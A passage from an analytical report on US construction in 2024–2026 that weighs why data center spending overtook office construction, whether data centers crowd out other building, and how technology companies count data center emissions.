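| 2024 | $53.0 billion | $39 billion | down 43% |

By this measure, about 70 percent of the decline between 2020 and 2024 had already happened by 2023, before the steep fall in dollar spending. The price index covers all nonresidential buildings, so the exact percentages may be wrong for offices, but the pattern fits CBRE's *Top-Quality Space Leads Broadening Office Market Recovery* (2026), which reports that office space under construction peaked in the second quarter of 2020.

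### Remote work and empty offices

Hybrid work reduces the need for space even if a company keeps all its staff. If employees come in three days a week, they can share desks, and the company can rent a smaller office when its lease ends. Because office leases often run for five or ten years, the effect on the market is gradual.

Office use had recovered to only 70 percent of its pre-pandemic level by late 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Office Recovery Strengthens As Vacancy Drops*. The accounting firm Plante Moran found in its *Office Real Estate Market Report 2025 Q3* that companies were leasing almost as much space in total as before the pandemic, but the typical lease was about 15 percent smaller than in 2015–2019. Paul Kedrosky, an analyst quoted in Building Design+Construction, argues that working from home has "permanently destroyed a layer of demand" for offices.

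"Permanently" may be too strong. CBRE found in July 2026 that office utilization had jumped 15 percentage points in a year. But new leases in the second quarter of 2026 still covered about 9 percent less space than the 2015–2019 average, according to Auchincloss (2026), in *What's Next for the U.S. Office Market?*

Offices begun before 2020 made the surplus worse. IBISWorld's *Office rental vacancy* describes a wave of these buildings opening just as demand weakened. The national vacancy rate averaged 12.7 percent in the five years before the pandemic, peaked at about 17.2 percent in early 2024 and was 15.8 percent in June 2026, according to figures from the brokerage Marcus & Millichap reported in CRE Daily's *Office Vacancy Drops But Market Gaps Widen Across US* (2026). The decline from the peak reversed less than a third of the increase.

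Other firms report higher vacancy rates because they count different sets of buildings. CBRE reported 18.3 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and Cushman & Wakefield's *U.S. Office Report* (2026) gave 19.8 percent for the third quarter. At any of these rates, most tenants looking for space can find it in an existing building.

### Rents, building costs and interest rates

A developer will start a new office only if the expected rent covers the running costs and gives a reasonable return on the money spent. Suppose an office cost $368 per square foot to build in 2020, running costs were $12 per square foot a year, and investors wanted a 6 percent return. These figures are invented, but the 36 percent rise in building costs is Richter's:

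| Situation | Building cost per square foot | Return required | Yearly rent needed per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $368 | 6% | $34 |
| After building costs rise | $500 | 6% | $42 |
| After interest rates rise too | $500 | 8% | $52 |

CBRE reports an average asking rent of $37.58 in the second quarter of 2026, but tenants were agreeing to pay about 10 percent less, or roughly $34. In the example, an average rent would have paid for a new building in 2020 but would fall far short now.

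Some locations can still support new offices. Auchincloss gives an average of $52.52 for high-quality space in central business districts, compared with $37.74 in the suburbs. Rents for newly built offices are rising by more than 20 percent a year, according to Building Design+Construction's *Office demand is rebounding toward pre-pandemic peaks* (2026). Construction is therefore concentrated in a few places. The property company Colliers found that ten markets accounted for 62 percent of the office space under construction at the end of 2025, with Manhattan well ahead of the rest (GlobeSt, *Office Reaches Post-Pandemic Equilibrium as Absorption Matches New Supply*, 2026).

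Higher interest rates make construction loans more expensive and raise the return investors want. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023. Projects already under way would have delayed the effect on spending by a year or so, which fits the steep drop in 2024.

Developers broke ground on only 7.4 million square feet of offices in 2025, a record low, even though interest rates had fallen. JLL attributed this partly to large investors still preferring other kinds of property (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *Office Construction Hits Historic Slowdown*). Investors who did want offices could often buy existing ones at a discount.

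Tighter lending probably contributed too, but there is less evidence for it. IBISWorld says only that financial tightening and falling property values added to distress in the market. Lending is also hard to separate from vacancy as a cause, because banks have good reason to refuse loans for new offices when nearby buildings are half empty.

### Renovations and conversions

The U.S. Census Bureau counts renovation as construction, and renovation seems to make up a large part of spending on general offices. Cushman & Wakefield counted 23 million square feet of offices under construction in the third quarter of 2026. At $500 per square foot, that space would cost $11.5 billion, or a little under $6 billion a year if builders took two years. General office spending was running at $45.9 billion a year in October. Even at $1,500 per square foot, the new buildings would account for less than two-fifths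 of that spending. The rest must be mainly renovation and buildings that the firm doesn't count, which could include small offices and headquarters that companies build for themselves. The Census Bureau also adds 25 percent for missing projects, which accounts for some of the difference.

Construction of new office space has fallen much further than spending on office construction. CBRE's count of space under construction dropped 87 percent between the second quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2026. General office spending fell 37 percent, from a peak annual rate of $72.9 billion in February 2020 to $45.9 billion in October 2026. Companies that no longer want new buildings still pay to refit old ones, sometimes to persuade staff to come in.

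Conversions of offices into housing are harder to place. The Bureau classifies projects by their end use, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's methodology pages. By that rule, turning an office into a hotel should count as lodging. The Bureau doesn't give an explicit rule for turning one into apartments, and its other rules leave a gap:

- The Census Bureau's statistics on new housing exclude homes created inside an existing building.
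- Its figure for private home improvements covers only owner-occupied housing, because it lost its source of data on rental property in 2008.

Some of the money spent on converting offices into rental apartments may therefore not appear anywhere in construction spending. The amount could be significant. In mid-2025, CBRE estimated that 23 million square feet of office conversions were under way and another 58 million were planned, according to First American's *Why Office Conversions Haven’t Moved the Market...Yet*. Both figures include conversions to uses other than housing.

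### How much each side closed the gap

In 2023, builders did $45 billion more work on general offices than on data centers. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared:

| | 2023 | 2025, before the revision | 2025, after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General offices | $65 billion | $45 billion | $51 billion |
| Data centers | $20 billion | $42 billion | $50 billion |
| Offices' lead | $45 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

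On the earlier figures, the gap between office and data center construction spending narrowed by $42 billion. Data center spending rose by $22 billion and office spending fell by $20 billion, so the fall in office spending accounted for 48 percent of the change.

In the revised figures, the gap narrowed by $44 billion. A $30 billion rise in data center spending accounted for 68 percent of that change, and a $14 billion fall in office spending accounted for the other 32 percent. This is the better estimate because it uses later data, and the revision didn't affect the 2023 figures. An error of $3 billion in the 2025 office estimate would move the split by only about 5 percentage points.

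Data center construction spending would have overtaken office construction spending even if the latter had never fallen, because it reached an annual rate of about $65 billion, the 2023 level for offices, around May 2026. The decline in office construction made the crossover happen roughly a year earlier. Since 2025, the growth of data center spending has accounted for more than 90 percent of the change in the gap between the two.

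### Whether machines are replacing office workers

Many people took the crossover as a sign that computers were replacing office staff. On the day the December figures came out, the financial blog ZeroHedge called it a symbolic moment and predicted that "machines, and not human workers will provide the bulk of US productivity". Its article also appears as Awesome Capital's *AI Takeover Complete* (2026).

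AI could reduce office construction without causing mass layoffs. Developers build new offices mainly to accommodate growth in the number of office workers. If companies use AI to do more work with the same staff, that growth stops and they don't need extra space. Developers also have to predict how many tenants there will be several years ahead, so they might stop building well before AI has much effect on employment. The same companies would be paying for more computing, which increases demand for data centers, so AI would explain both the fall in office construction and the rise in data center construction.

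Some of the employment data fit this. PwC's *Property Type Outlook* reports that in late 2025, jobs in industries whose staff mostly work in offices were about 1 percent below their April 2023 peak, and technology jobs were 4.4 percent below their 2022 peak. JLL found that four office-using industries lost 97,000 jobs over three months in early 2026 while total employment rose by 17,000, according to GlobeSt's *Office Leasing Momentum Meets Rising Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026). Marcus & Millichap says developers have been reacting to weaker white-collar job growth. CommercialCafe's *Construction Pipeline Continues to Bottom Out as AI Expansion Adds to Uncertainty* (2026) lists AI among the reasons for doubt about future demand.

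Remote work explains the early decline in office construction much better than AI does. The amount of office space under construction started falling in 2020, and builders did less office work in 2022 than in 2020, after adjusting for higher prices. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so AI could have had a large effect only on the later part of the decline.

The decline in office-using employment, about 1 percent, also seems too small to explain the fall in general office spending, which was 19 percent in 2024 alone. Job openings in JLL's four industries rose by 34,000 in the same three months that employment fell, which makes it less likely that companies were permanently replacing those workers.

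Offices were filling up in 2026 as AI became much more capable, whereas they should have been emptying if machines were replacing office workers on a large scale. JLL counted five consecutive quarters in which tenants moved into more space than they left (Rowden (2026), in *U.S. Office Market Dynamics, Q3 2026*), and CBRE had already counted nine by mid-year. Technology hubs were among the leaders, with vacancy in San Francisco falling by 4.1 percentage points over the year to the third quarter, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Even in Northern Virginia, one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, office availability reached a ten-year low as AI and defense companies took space (Cornfield (2026), in *NoVA Office Vacancy Falls Again as AI, Defense Demand Builds*).

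AI may be one reason developers are still reluctant to build, and it could reduce office employment more in future. It is also a major cause of the rise in data center spending. But the crossover is poor evidence that AI is replacing office workers, because it would have happened by mid-2026 even if office construction had not fallen.

### Whether office building has stabilized

Demand for offices had stabilized by 2026, and the amount of new space under construction had probably stopped falling, but it was unclear whether spending had. General office spending fell 1 percent in October, to a rate about 10 percent below the estimated total for 2025.

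Property companies disagree about how much space is under construction, but most of the more recent counts suggest that the low point has passed. The earliest of them, by the property company Newmark, appears in GlobeSt's *Office Construction Falls to 14-Year Low as Tenant Concessions Surge* (2026):

| Count | Date | Square feet under construction | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newmark, in GlobeSt | First quarter of 2026 | 17.2 million | lowest in 14 years |
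| CommercialCafe | April 2026 | 29.4 million | up slightly |
| CBRE | Second quarter of 2026 | 15.4 million | down slightly |
| Cushman & Wakefield | Third quarter of 2026 | 23 million | up 20% since the first quarter |

The increase that Cushman & Wakefield found, about 4 million square feet, is too small to change the spending figures much. At $500 per square foot spread over two years, it would add roughly $1 billion a year, or about 2 percent of general office spending.

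Developers completed 7.1 million square feet of office space in the first three quarters of 2026, the lowest total for those months in more than 30 years. The average since 2000 is 12.2 million per quarter. Total office space is shrinking because owners are converting or demolishing old buildings faster than developers are adding new ones. JLL estimates that it has fallen by more than 45 million square feet since late 2023.

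A shrinking stock of offices should eventually push rents high enough to justify more construction. Marcus & Millichap's *3Q26 Office Outlook* (2026) notes that empty space is increasingly concentrated in a small group of struggling buildings, so tenants who want a good office may have fewer choices than the national vacancy rate implies.

Borrowing costs could delay a recovery. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. In a survey for 2026, contractors were already more pessimistic about private office construction than they had been a year earlier, according to AGC's *Construction Spending Increases 0.5 Percent in October* (2026). Large offices take more than two years to build, so even if developers start more of them in 2027, much of the spending will come in 2028 and later.

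## What happened to other kinds of construction

Data center construction boomed while the construction industry as a whole was shrinking. In September 2026 total spending ran at an annual rate of $2,186.1 billion, 2.7 percent below a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau. The biggest declines were in housing and factories:

| Annual rate | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change | Percent change |
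|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private housing | $931.2 billion | $848.8 billion | down $82.4 billion | –8.9% |
| Private factories | $203.7 billion | $167.2 billion | down $36.5 billion | –17.9% |
| Private office category, including data centers | $104.4 billion | $145.6 billion | up $41.3 billion | +39.5% |
| Private power | $153.1 billion | $171.7 billion | up $18.6 billion | +12.1% |
| All other private construction except housing | $311.9 billion | $306.0 billion | down $5.9 billion | –1.9% |
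| Public construction | $541.4 billion | $546.8 billion | up $5.4 billion | +1.0% |
| All construction | $2,245.8 billion | $2,186.1 billion | down $59.7 billion | –2.7% |

The fifth row combines many kinds of building. Spending fell 4.4 percent on shops and warehouses and 7.4 percent on private schools, but rose 20.9 percent on religious buildings. Prices rose over the year, so the amount of work fell by more than spending did.

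Total spending recovered somewhat in October, rising to $2,215.7 billion from a revised $2,179.7 billion in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Total Construction Spending* (2026), which republishes the Census series. That was still 1.1 percent below October 2025, the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported in *สหรัฐเผยการใช้จ่ายด้านการก่อสร้างเพิ่มขึ้นมากกว่าคาดในเดือนต.ค* (2026).

Housing probably accounted for most of the October increase. Obando reported in *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026) that private construction rose 2.1 percent, but private nonresidential construction rose only 1 percent. Housing must therefore have risen by about 3 percent. The nonresidential increase was about $8 billion, roughly the same as the increase in data centers, so the rest of that sector was flat.

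Over the year to October, data center spending rose by about $51 billion while total construction spending fell by about $25 billion. Spending on all other construction therefore fell by about $76 billion, or 3.5 percent.

### Factories, housing and power

Factory construction boomed after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized semiconductor plants, but spending began to decline in late 2024. The decline had slowed by the summer of 2026, with spending at an annual rate of $171.4 billion in May and $167.2 billion in September, but spending fell again in October. Investment in clean-technology manufacturing, which was also subsidized, fell 11 percent in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Factory Construction Falls as Clean-Tech Capacity Keeps Growing* (2026).

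Most of the decline in housing spending was in improvements to existing homes. Spending on new single-family houses fell 2.4 percent over the year and spending on new apartment buildings hardly changed, according to the Census Bureau's September release. Subtracting both from the housing total leaves $329.5 billion for improvements, down 18 percent from $401.9 billion a year earlier. That accounts for $72 billion of the $82 billion decline.

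About $49 billion of the drop in home improvement spending came in September. Homeowners are unlikely to have cut their spending by 13 percent in a month, and October's rebound suggests that the September estimate was too low. Housing construction spending probably did fall over the year, but by less than 8.9 percent.

High mortgage rates are the usual explanation for weak residential construction. *Construction spending slides 1.9% as mortgage rates weigh on homes* (Once, 2026) attributes weakness in both renovation and new building to these rates. The average 30-year rate was about 6.66 percent by the end of August, almost 0.7 percentage points higher than when the war with Iran began in February, according to *US construction spending drops to nearly three-year low in July* (Mutikani, 2026). Builders also had a glut of unsold houses.

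Housing permits, an early sign of future building, were still falling in October. Local authorities issued them at an annual rate of 1,295,000 homes, 8.7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Construction, October 2026* (2026). Housing starts were up 2.8 percent, but the margin of error was 16.5 points, so starts may have fallen.

Power construction grew partly because of data centers. Counting public and private projects together, it ran at $191.7 billion in September, compared with $170.2 billion for factories. A year earlier, factories had been ahead by more than $30 billion. The Census Bureau doesn't record which customers a power plant or transmission line will serve, so these figures don't show how much of the $18.6 billion increase in private power work was for data centers. The data center construction figures don't include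 any of that work.

### Private construction without data centers

Private nonresidential spending excluding data centers fell 7.9 percent in the year to June 2026, according to an Associated Builders and Contractors calculation reported in Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom*. Even with data centers included, private nonresidential spending had fallen more than 7 percent from its April 2025 peak of $806.1 billion.

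Factories accounted for about $46 billion of the 7.9 percent decline, which totaled about $58 billion. Spending on factory construction fell 21.4 percent over the same year, according to *Data center boom masks 7.9% decline in private nonresidential construction spending* (Capkun, 2026). Excluding both factories and data centers, spending fell only about 2 percent.

The 7.9 percent figure is also out of date. The Census Bureau has since raised its estimate of private nonresidential spending in June from $745.3 billion to $758.9 billion, and little of the revision was in data centers. With the new estimate, the decline excluding data centers was roughly 6 percent. By September it had narrowed to about 3.5 percent, partly because power construction grew and factory construction fell more slowly. The September calculation assumes data center spending of about $95 billion, compared with a little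 over $50 billion a year earlier.

Forecasters expect data center construction to keep outpacing other commercial construction. In *Uneven Growth Persists Across Nonresidential Construction as Economic Uncertainty Lingers*, the American Institute of Architects forecasts that spending on commercial buildings will rise 4.8 percent in 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Without data centers, spending would fall 1 percent in 2026 and rise 1 percent in 2027.

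### How data centers could crowd out other projects

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending reduces another by competing for the same limited resources. Data centers compete with other buildings for three resources in particular.

Electrical systems make up about half the cost of building a data center. At October's rate, spending on them comes to $50 billion to $57 billion a year, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Training an electrician takes years, so the number of electricians can't grow that fast. Contractors who need them sooner have to pay more to hire them away from other work.

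Data centers, hospitals, factories and apartment blocks all need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control and protect a building's supply. If data center developers reserve a manufacturer's output years ahead, a hospital may have to wait or pay more for its equipment.

Lenders and bond investors will lend only a limited amount at any given interest rate. Heavy borrowing for data centers can raise rates for other borrowers or lead a bank to turn down a loan it would otherwise have made. On a $500 million factory loan, one extra percentage point of interest costs $5 million a year.

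Higher electrical bids, equipment delays and more expensive loans can each stop a project without anyone mentioning data centers. Suppose a hospital has budgeted $100 million for a new wing. Electrical bids come in $5 million higher than expected, a six-month wait for switchgear adds interest costs, and the loan is more expensive. The board postpones the wing and cites cost as the reason.

Ken Simonson of the Associated General Contractors of America said in December that projects other than data centers and power were "being held back". Data center borrowing is limiting manufacturers' access to capital, according to *Data centers fueled a building boom. Now it’s a fight for capital* (Obando, 2026).

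### Evidence from wages, backlogs and prices

The wage evidence best supports the view that data centers are crowding out other construction. Oxford Economics found that costs were rising about twice as fast in the main data center markets as in the country as a whole, which is what competition for local workers would produce. Construction job openings reached a ten-month high in May. *Data centers dominate construction's latest economic reports* (Obando, 2026) reports that Anirban Basu of Associated Builders and Contractors thought this probably reflected "exceptional demand" for roles critical to data centers.

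Higher pay for electricians in Northern Virginia doesn't show that anyone there gave up on building a school, because it could also attract workers from places with less construction.

Contractors' backlogs point the other way. A backlog is the work a contractor has under contract but hasn't yet done, and Associated Builders and Contractors measures it in months. The two most recent surveys appear in Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (2026):

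| Contractors | Reported in August 2026 | September survey | October survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| With data center work | 11.0 months | 11.3 months | 11.5 months |
| Without data center work | 8.5 months | 8.3 months | 7.6 months |

Contractors without data center projects were running out of work, which suggests that a shortage of workers was not the main thing holding back other projects. If it had been, jobs would have taken longer and these contractors' backlogs would have grown. Basu attributed October's drop in the overall backlog largely to worsening prospects for these firms, which make up 88 percent of the group's members, as Obando reported in *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (2026).

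Data center construction could still be crowding out other projects by tightening credit or raising prices, even where backlogs are short, because a project that an owner shelves for lack of a loan never enters a contractor's backlog. The comparison between the two groups of contractors is also imperfect, because firms that win data center contracts are probably larger, and large firms tend to have longer backlogs anyway.

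The backlog for heavy industrial work rose to a 15-month high in October, which counts against the claim that manufacturers can't get capital. But that category may include energy projects as well as factories, so the evidence is weak.

Construction inputs cost 11.2 percent more in September 2026 than a year earlier, the largest increase in nearly four years (Obando, 2026, *Construction’s latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work*). The increase must have stopped some projects. Contractors absorbed much of it instead of passing it on, and more than a quarter of them expected their profit margins to shrink. Contractors usually absorb higher costs because they are afraid of losing the job, whereas firms with more work than they could handle would have raised their prices.

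Data centers explain only some of the price increase. KPMG reported these changes over the year to July or August:

| Input | Increase | Cause given by KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 44% | none given |
| Aluminum | 40% | capacity problems and tariffs |
| Steel | 22% | strong demand and tariffs |
| Copper | 18% | a mine outage and demand from AI, on top of tariffs |

Copper is the clearest example of data centers raising costs for other builders, but its price rose the least of the four. Diesel prices affect almost every project because trucks carry most building materials, but data centers are unlikely to be the main reason diesel became expensive.

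Data center spending rose by about 47 percent between May and September 2026. Over the same four months, private nonresidential spending outside offices, data centers, power and factories rose 0.6 percent, from $304.3 billion to $306.0 billion. It should have fallen if data centers were strongly and immediately crowding out other construction.

The test has two weaknesses. Rising prices could have hidden a small fall in the amount of work. If owners canceled projects in the summer of 2026, much of the drop in spending would come in 2027, because builders continue projects they have already started.

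### Rival explanations

The end of the subsidized boom explains the decline in factory construction better than competition from data centers does. Spending on factories peaked in late 2024, when data centers were still a fairly small category. In the year to October 2025 it fell by nearly 10 percent, more than the entire decline in private nonresidential construction. Basu blamed the completion of large CHIPS Act projects and "the stiff headwind of trade policy", according to Metal Construction News. Construction Dive wrote that data centers had "swiftly" supplanted factories as contractors' main source of growth. The timing suggests that data centers took up workers whom the factory projects no longer needed, rather than drawing them away.

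Interest rates are the main rival explanation for housing, and they also affect shops, hotels and offices. But they aren't entirely separate from data centers. KPMG noted that public and private borrowing was expanding while long-term rates stayed high, and data center developers are among the largest new borrowers. The war, inflation and government deficits also put upward pressure on rates, and separating the effect of data centers from these would take a model of the whole credit market.

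Tariffs raise the cost of imported metals and equipment. They also make owners hesitate, because a company can't easily judge whether a new factory will be profitable without knowing which tariffs will apply when it opens. AIA's *January 2026 Consensus Construction Forecast* argued that this uncertainty "often encourages inaction" in investment decisions.

The Associated General Contractors of America has given more than one explanation. Its *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier* (2026) described soft demand for most types of project. A month later, its *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) warned of limited labor, rising materials and interest costs, and delays in federal highway funding. Soft demand and a shortage of workers are nearly opposite problems, though a large country can have both at once in different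 places and trades.

Data centers have probably delayed some projects or made them more expensive, especially those that need a lot of electrical work in regions with many data centers. But they are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in factory or housing construction, which together account for almost all of the fall in private construction.

### Limits of the spending totals

The spending totals count only work that builders did, so they don't show a hospital wing that a board canceled or why the board canceled it. Measuring how much data centers crowded out other construction requires comparing actual construction with what would have happened without the data center boom, which no survey can observe.

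The totals also don't separate prices from quantities. If a shortage of electricians doubles the cost of wiring a school, spending on schools goes up even if builders do no more work.

Imputation could also hide delays. The Census Bureau apparently estimates missing data from other projects of any type, so fast progress on the data centers that do report could raise the estimate for a large hospital stalled by a lack of switchgear.

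Researchers could get better evidence by comparing bids, delays and cancellations for individual projects in counties where data center work has surged with those in similar counties where it has not. The comparison would still miss the effect on interest rates, which are much the same across counties.

### Contribution to gross domestic product

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced in a country. Official statisticians add consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. A privately owned data center counts as investment in at least two ways. The building is investment in structures, like factories and shops, while the servers and the chips inside them are investment in equipment. New houses are counted separately, as residential investment.

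A dollar spent on a data center's building usually adds more to US GDP than a dollar spent on its servers. If a company buys a $1 million server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. Most of the value of construction comes from American workers and firms, although imported transformers and steel reduce the amount it adds to GDP.

No widely reported estimate for 2026 isolates the buildings, but a rough one takes only a few steps:

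1. Data center construction was about $50 billion in 2025, and Construction Analytics forecasts $80 billion for 2026.
2. If prices rise 5.2 percent, the $80 billion is worth about $76 billion at 2025 prices, an increase of $26 billion.
3. US GDP was roughly $31 trillion in 2025, and $26 billion is 0.08 percent of that.

The buildings would therefore add about 0.08 percentage points to growth in 2026, before subtracting imported materials. The American Institute of Architects forecast in January that the economy would grow by about 2.5 percent, so the buildings would supply about 3 percent of that growth. The contribution was larger late in the year, at about 0.15 percentage points over the 12 months to October by the same method.

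Despite these gains, Mutikani reports that business investment in structures fell in the second quarter of 2026 for the tenth quarter in a row, as the drop in factory building offset some of the lift from AI. KPMG called construction a drag on growth at the start of the year and expected it to remain one.

Most AI investment goes to equipment rather than buildings. KPMG found a little under $400 billion a year of data center construction and equipment in the second-quarter national accounts. Data center construction was running at an annual rate of about $65 billion in May, or roughly a sixth of that total. Based on what companies were spending, KPMG estimated that the true total was approaching $1 trillion and concluded that the official data probably understate the boom. If so, the official figure for buildings may also be too low.

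### Jobs

Construction employment fell by 3,000 in October 2026, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Data center spending rose 8 percent that month. The unemployment rate among construction workers was 3.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent across all industries.

The number of construction workers on data centers can only be estimated. The whole construction industry employs about 8.3 million people and does about $2.2 trillion of work a year, or roughly $267,000 per worker. At that ratio, October's rate of data center spending would support about 400,000 jobs, up from about 200,000 a year earlier. The true numbers are probably lower, because electrical and cooling equipment makes up so much of a data center's cost.

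Most data center construction jobs are not extra jobs for the country. Total construction employment was slightly down in October, so many of the people building data centers must have come from other building work or would otherwise have found some. Their data center jobs also last only until the site is finished.

A finished data center needs technicians, engineers and security guards, but far fewer people than an office that cost the same to build. A one-gigawatt data center costs $12 billion to build, not counting its servers. At $500 per square foot, that would pay for 24 million square feet of offices. At 200 square feet per person, those offices would hold 120,000 workers, far more than any data center employs.

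The comparison overstates the benefit of new offices, because building one doesn't create the jobs inside it. With so much office space vacant in 2026, most companies that moved into a new building could have put the same staff in an existing one. A town also collects property tax from a data center, unless it has agreed to waive the tax, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people work there.

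## How data centers enter technology companies' emissions accounts

A data center adds to a technology company's reported emissions through the fuel burned on site, the electricity bought to run it, and the materials and equipment that go into it. The 2026 reports from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all show double-digit increases in emissions. Most of these companies' reported emissions come from their supply chains, which include construction and servers.

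The four companies' accounts cover their worldwide operations, so they don't match the US construction figures in scope. Emissions are in tonnes of carbon dioxide, with other greenhouse gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

### The three scopes

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development.

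| Scope | What it covers | Examples at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions from the company's own equipment | Diesel for backup generators, leaking refrigerant |
| 2 | Emissions from making the energy it buys | Electricity for servers and cooling |
| 3 | Emissions elsewhere in its supply chain, and from customers using its products | Concrete, steel, chips, fuel for construction machinery |

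Scope 1 emissions are a tiny share of the total for most technology companies. At Microsoft they were 170,887 tonnes, or 0.8 percent of the total, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

That could change as companies build gas plants for their data centers. The emissions count as scope 1 if the company runs the turbines itself, and as scope 2 if it buys the electricity from a utility that owns the plant. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, with a combined capacity of more than 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta's data centers. Those emissions would fall under Meta's scope 2.

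Data center buildings and servers mostly go into "capital goods", one of the 15 categories of Scope 3 emissions. This category is broader than the Census Bureau's construction figure, which leaves servers out.

### Why construction counts before a building opens

Embodied emissions are the greenhouse gases released in making a building's materials and equipment and in constructing it. A company spreads the cost of a building over many years in its financial accounts, but under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol it reports all the embodied emissions up front. Google, for instance, estimates its construction emissions partly from the floor area it builds each year.

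Take an invented data center that needs two years of construction and then uses 1 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year:

| Emissions in tonnes | First year of construction | Second year of construction | First year of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building (scope 3) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Servers (scope 3) | 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Backup generators (scope 1) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Electricity (scope 2) | 0 | 0 | 350,000 |
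| Total | 50,000 | 350,000 | 351,000 |

The company reports 400,000 tonnes before the data center starts operating. A building boom therefore raises reported emissions quickly, even if every new data center will run on clean power. If the company stopped building, its scope 3 emissions would soon drop, though it would still report emissions from replacement servers.

### Leased data centers

If the company leases the same data center from a developer, the developer buys the concrete and steel, so the building's 100,000 tonnes belong in the developer's scope 3. The standard lets the tenant leave them out, but the tenant still reports the 300,000 tonnes for its own servers. If the developer doesn't publish emissions accounts, the construction emissions may not appear in any company's accounts. More than half of the capacity that JLL counted as under construction in North America in mid-2026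 was for lease, so the amount left out could be large.

Leasing can also change the scope in which a company reports electricity. A company normally puts electricity in scope 2 if it controls how the site operates. Google does this for the servers it runs in leased data centers, but in 2025 it put the overhead electricity at those sites, such as power for cooling, in scope 3, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's figures. Google reported 555,000 tonnes of emissions from leased assets in scope 3. Counting those emissions in scope 2 would have raised the combined total for scopes 1 and 2 from 2.9 million to 3.5 million tonnes.

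Meta (2023) likewise put overhead electricity in leased data centers in scope 3, along with the electricity it bought for construction.

### Two ways of counting electricity

The grid method, officially "location-based", multiplies the electricity a building uses by the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. The contract method, officially "market-based", counts electricity as zero-emission if the company has bought an equal amount of clean power.

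Suppose that the local grid emits 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and that the company has contracts with wind and solar farms for 900,000 of the 1 million megawatt-hours its data center uses:

- **Grid method:** 1,000,000 × 0.35 = 350,000 tonnes
- **Contract method:** (1,000,000 – 900,000) × 0.35 = 35,000 tonnes

The company usually puts the lower figure in its headline total.

The difference is greatest in North America, where contracts remove almost all of Microsoft's electricity emissions from its accounts:

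| Emissions from purchased energy in North America | Grid method | Contract method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6,273,714 tonnes | 1,232 tonnes |
| Google | 11,669,400 tonnes | 783,700 tonnes |

Under the grid method, a company gets no credit for paying for a new solar farm, except through the farm's small effect on the grid's average emissions. Under the contract method, it can get credit for purchases that do almost nothing to reduce emissions. A wind farm earns a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and it can sell the certificates separately from the electricity. If the wind farm has been running for years, buying its certificates probably won't lead anyone to build another. S&P Global (2026) notes that critics have long called this greenwashing.

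The contract method can also count the same clean power twice. If one company buys a solar farm's certificates, its neighbors may still use a grid average that includes the farm. For electricity not covered by contracts, companies in Europe can use a "residual" emissions rate, which excludes clean power that other buyers have claimed. Ernst & Young notes in its report on Google that no comparable rates are available elsewhere.

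*Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner* (Webber, 2026) describes proposed changes to the reporting rules that would require clean power to come from the same region as the data center and be generated during the hours when it uses electricity. If all the contracts in the example were for solar power, and the data center used only 400,000 megawatt-hours while the sun was shining, the other 600,000 would count at the grid rate. Its reported electricity emissions would rise from 35,000 to 210,000 tonnes with no change in its operations.

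### The figures in the 2026 reports

These are the full totals, including all three scopes:

| Company | Contract method | Increase over a year earlier | Grid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.9 million tonnes | 16% | – |
| Microsoft | 21.1 million tonnes | 27% | 30.4 million tonnes |
| Google | 18.8 million tonnes | about 24% | 31.2 million tonnes |
| Meta | 11.9 million tonnes | 45% | 21.7 million tonnes |

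The grid method totals for Microsoft and Google are sums of their published figures. They are slightly too low because some scope 3 items still reflect clean power contracts. Microsoft's reporting year ended on 30 June 2025, six months before the other companies', so its figures exclude the second half of 2025, when data center construction was speeding up.

The next table separates buildings and equipment from electricity:

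| Company | Capital goods, including buildings and servers | Electricity, contract method | Electricity, grid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | part of 61 million tonnes for its supply chain | 4.0 million tonnes | – |
| Microsoft | 9.0 million tonnes | 2.7 million tonnes | 12.0 million tonnes |
| Google | 9.0 million tonnes | 2.8 million tonnes | 15.1 million tonnes |
| Meta | about 8.7 million tonnes | close to zero | about 8.3 million tonnes |

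Meta's figures in this table are estimates based on its 2024 emissions and reported growth rates. Google's capital goods figure includes a small amount of emissions from customers' use of its products.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft reports a headline increase of 25 percent, from 16.2 million to 20.3 million tonnes. These totals are slightly lower because the company applies its own criteria to three scope 3 categories, taking credit for items such as sustainable aviation fuel certificates. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to data center expansion and to the company's decision to stop using certificates from existing renewable projects.

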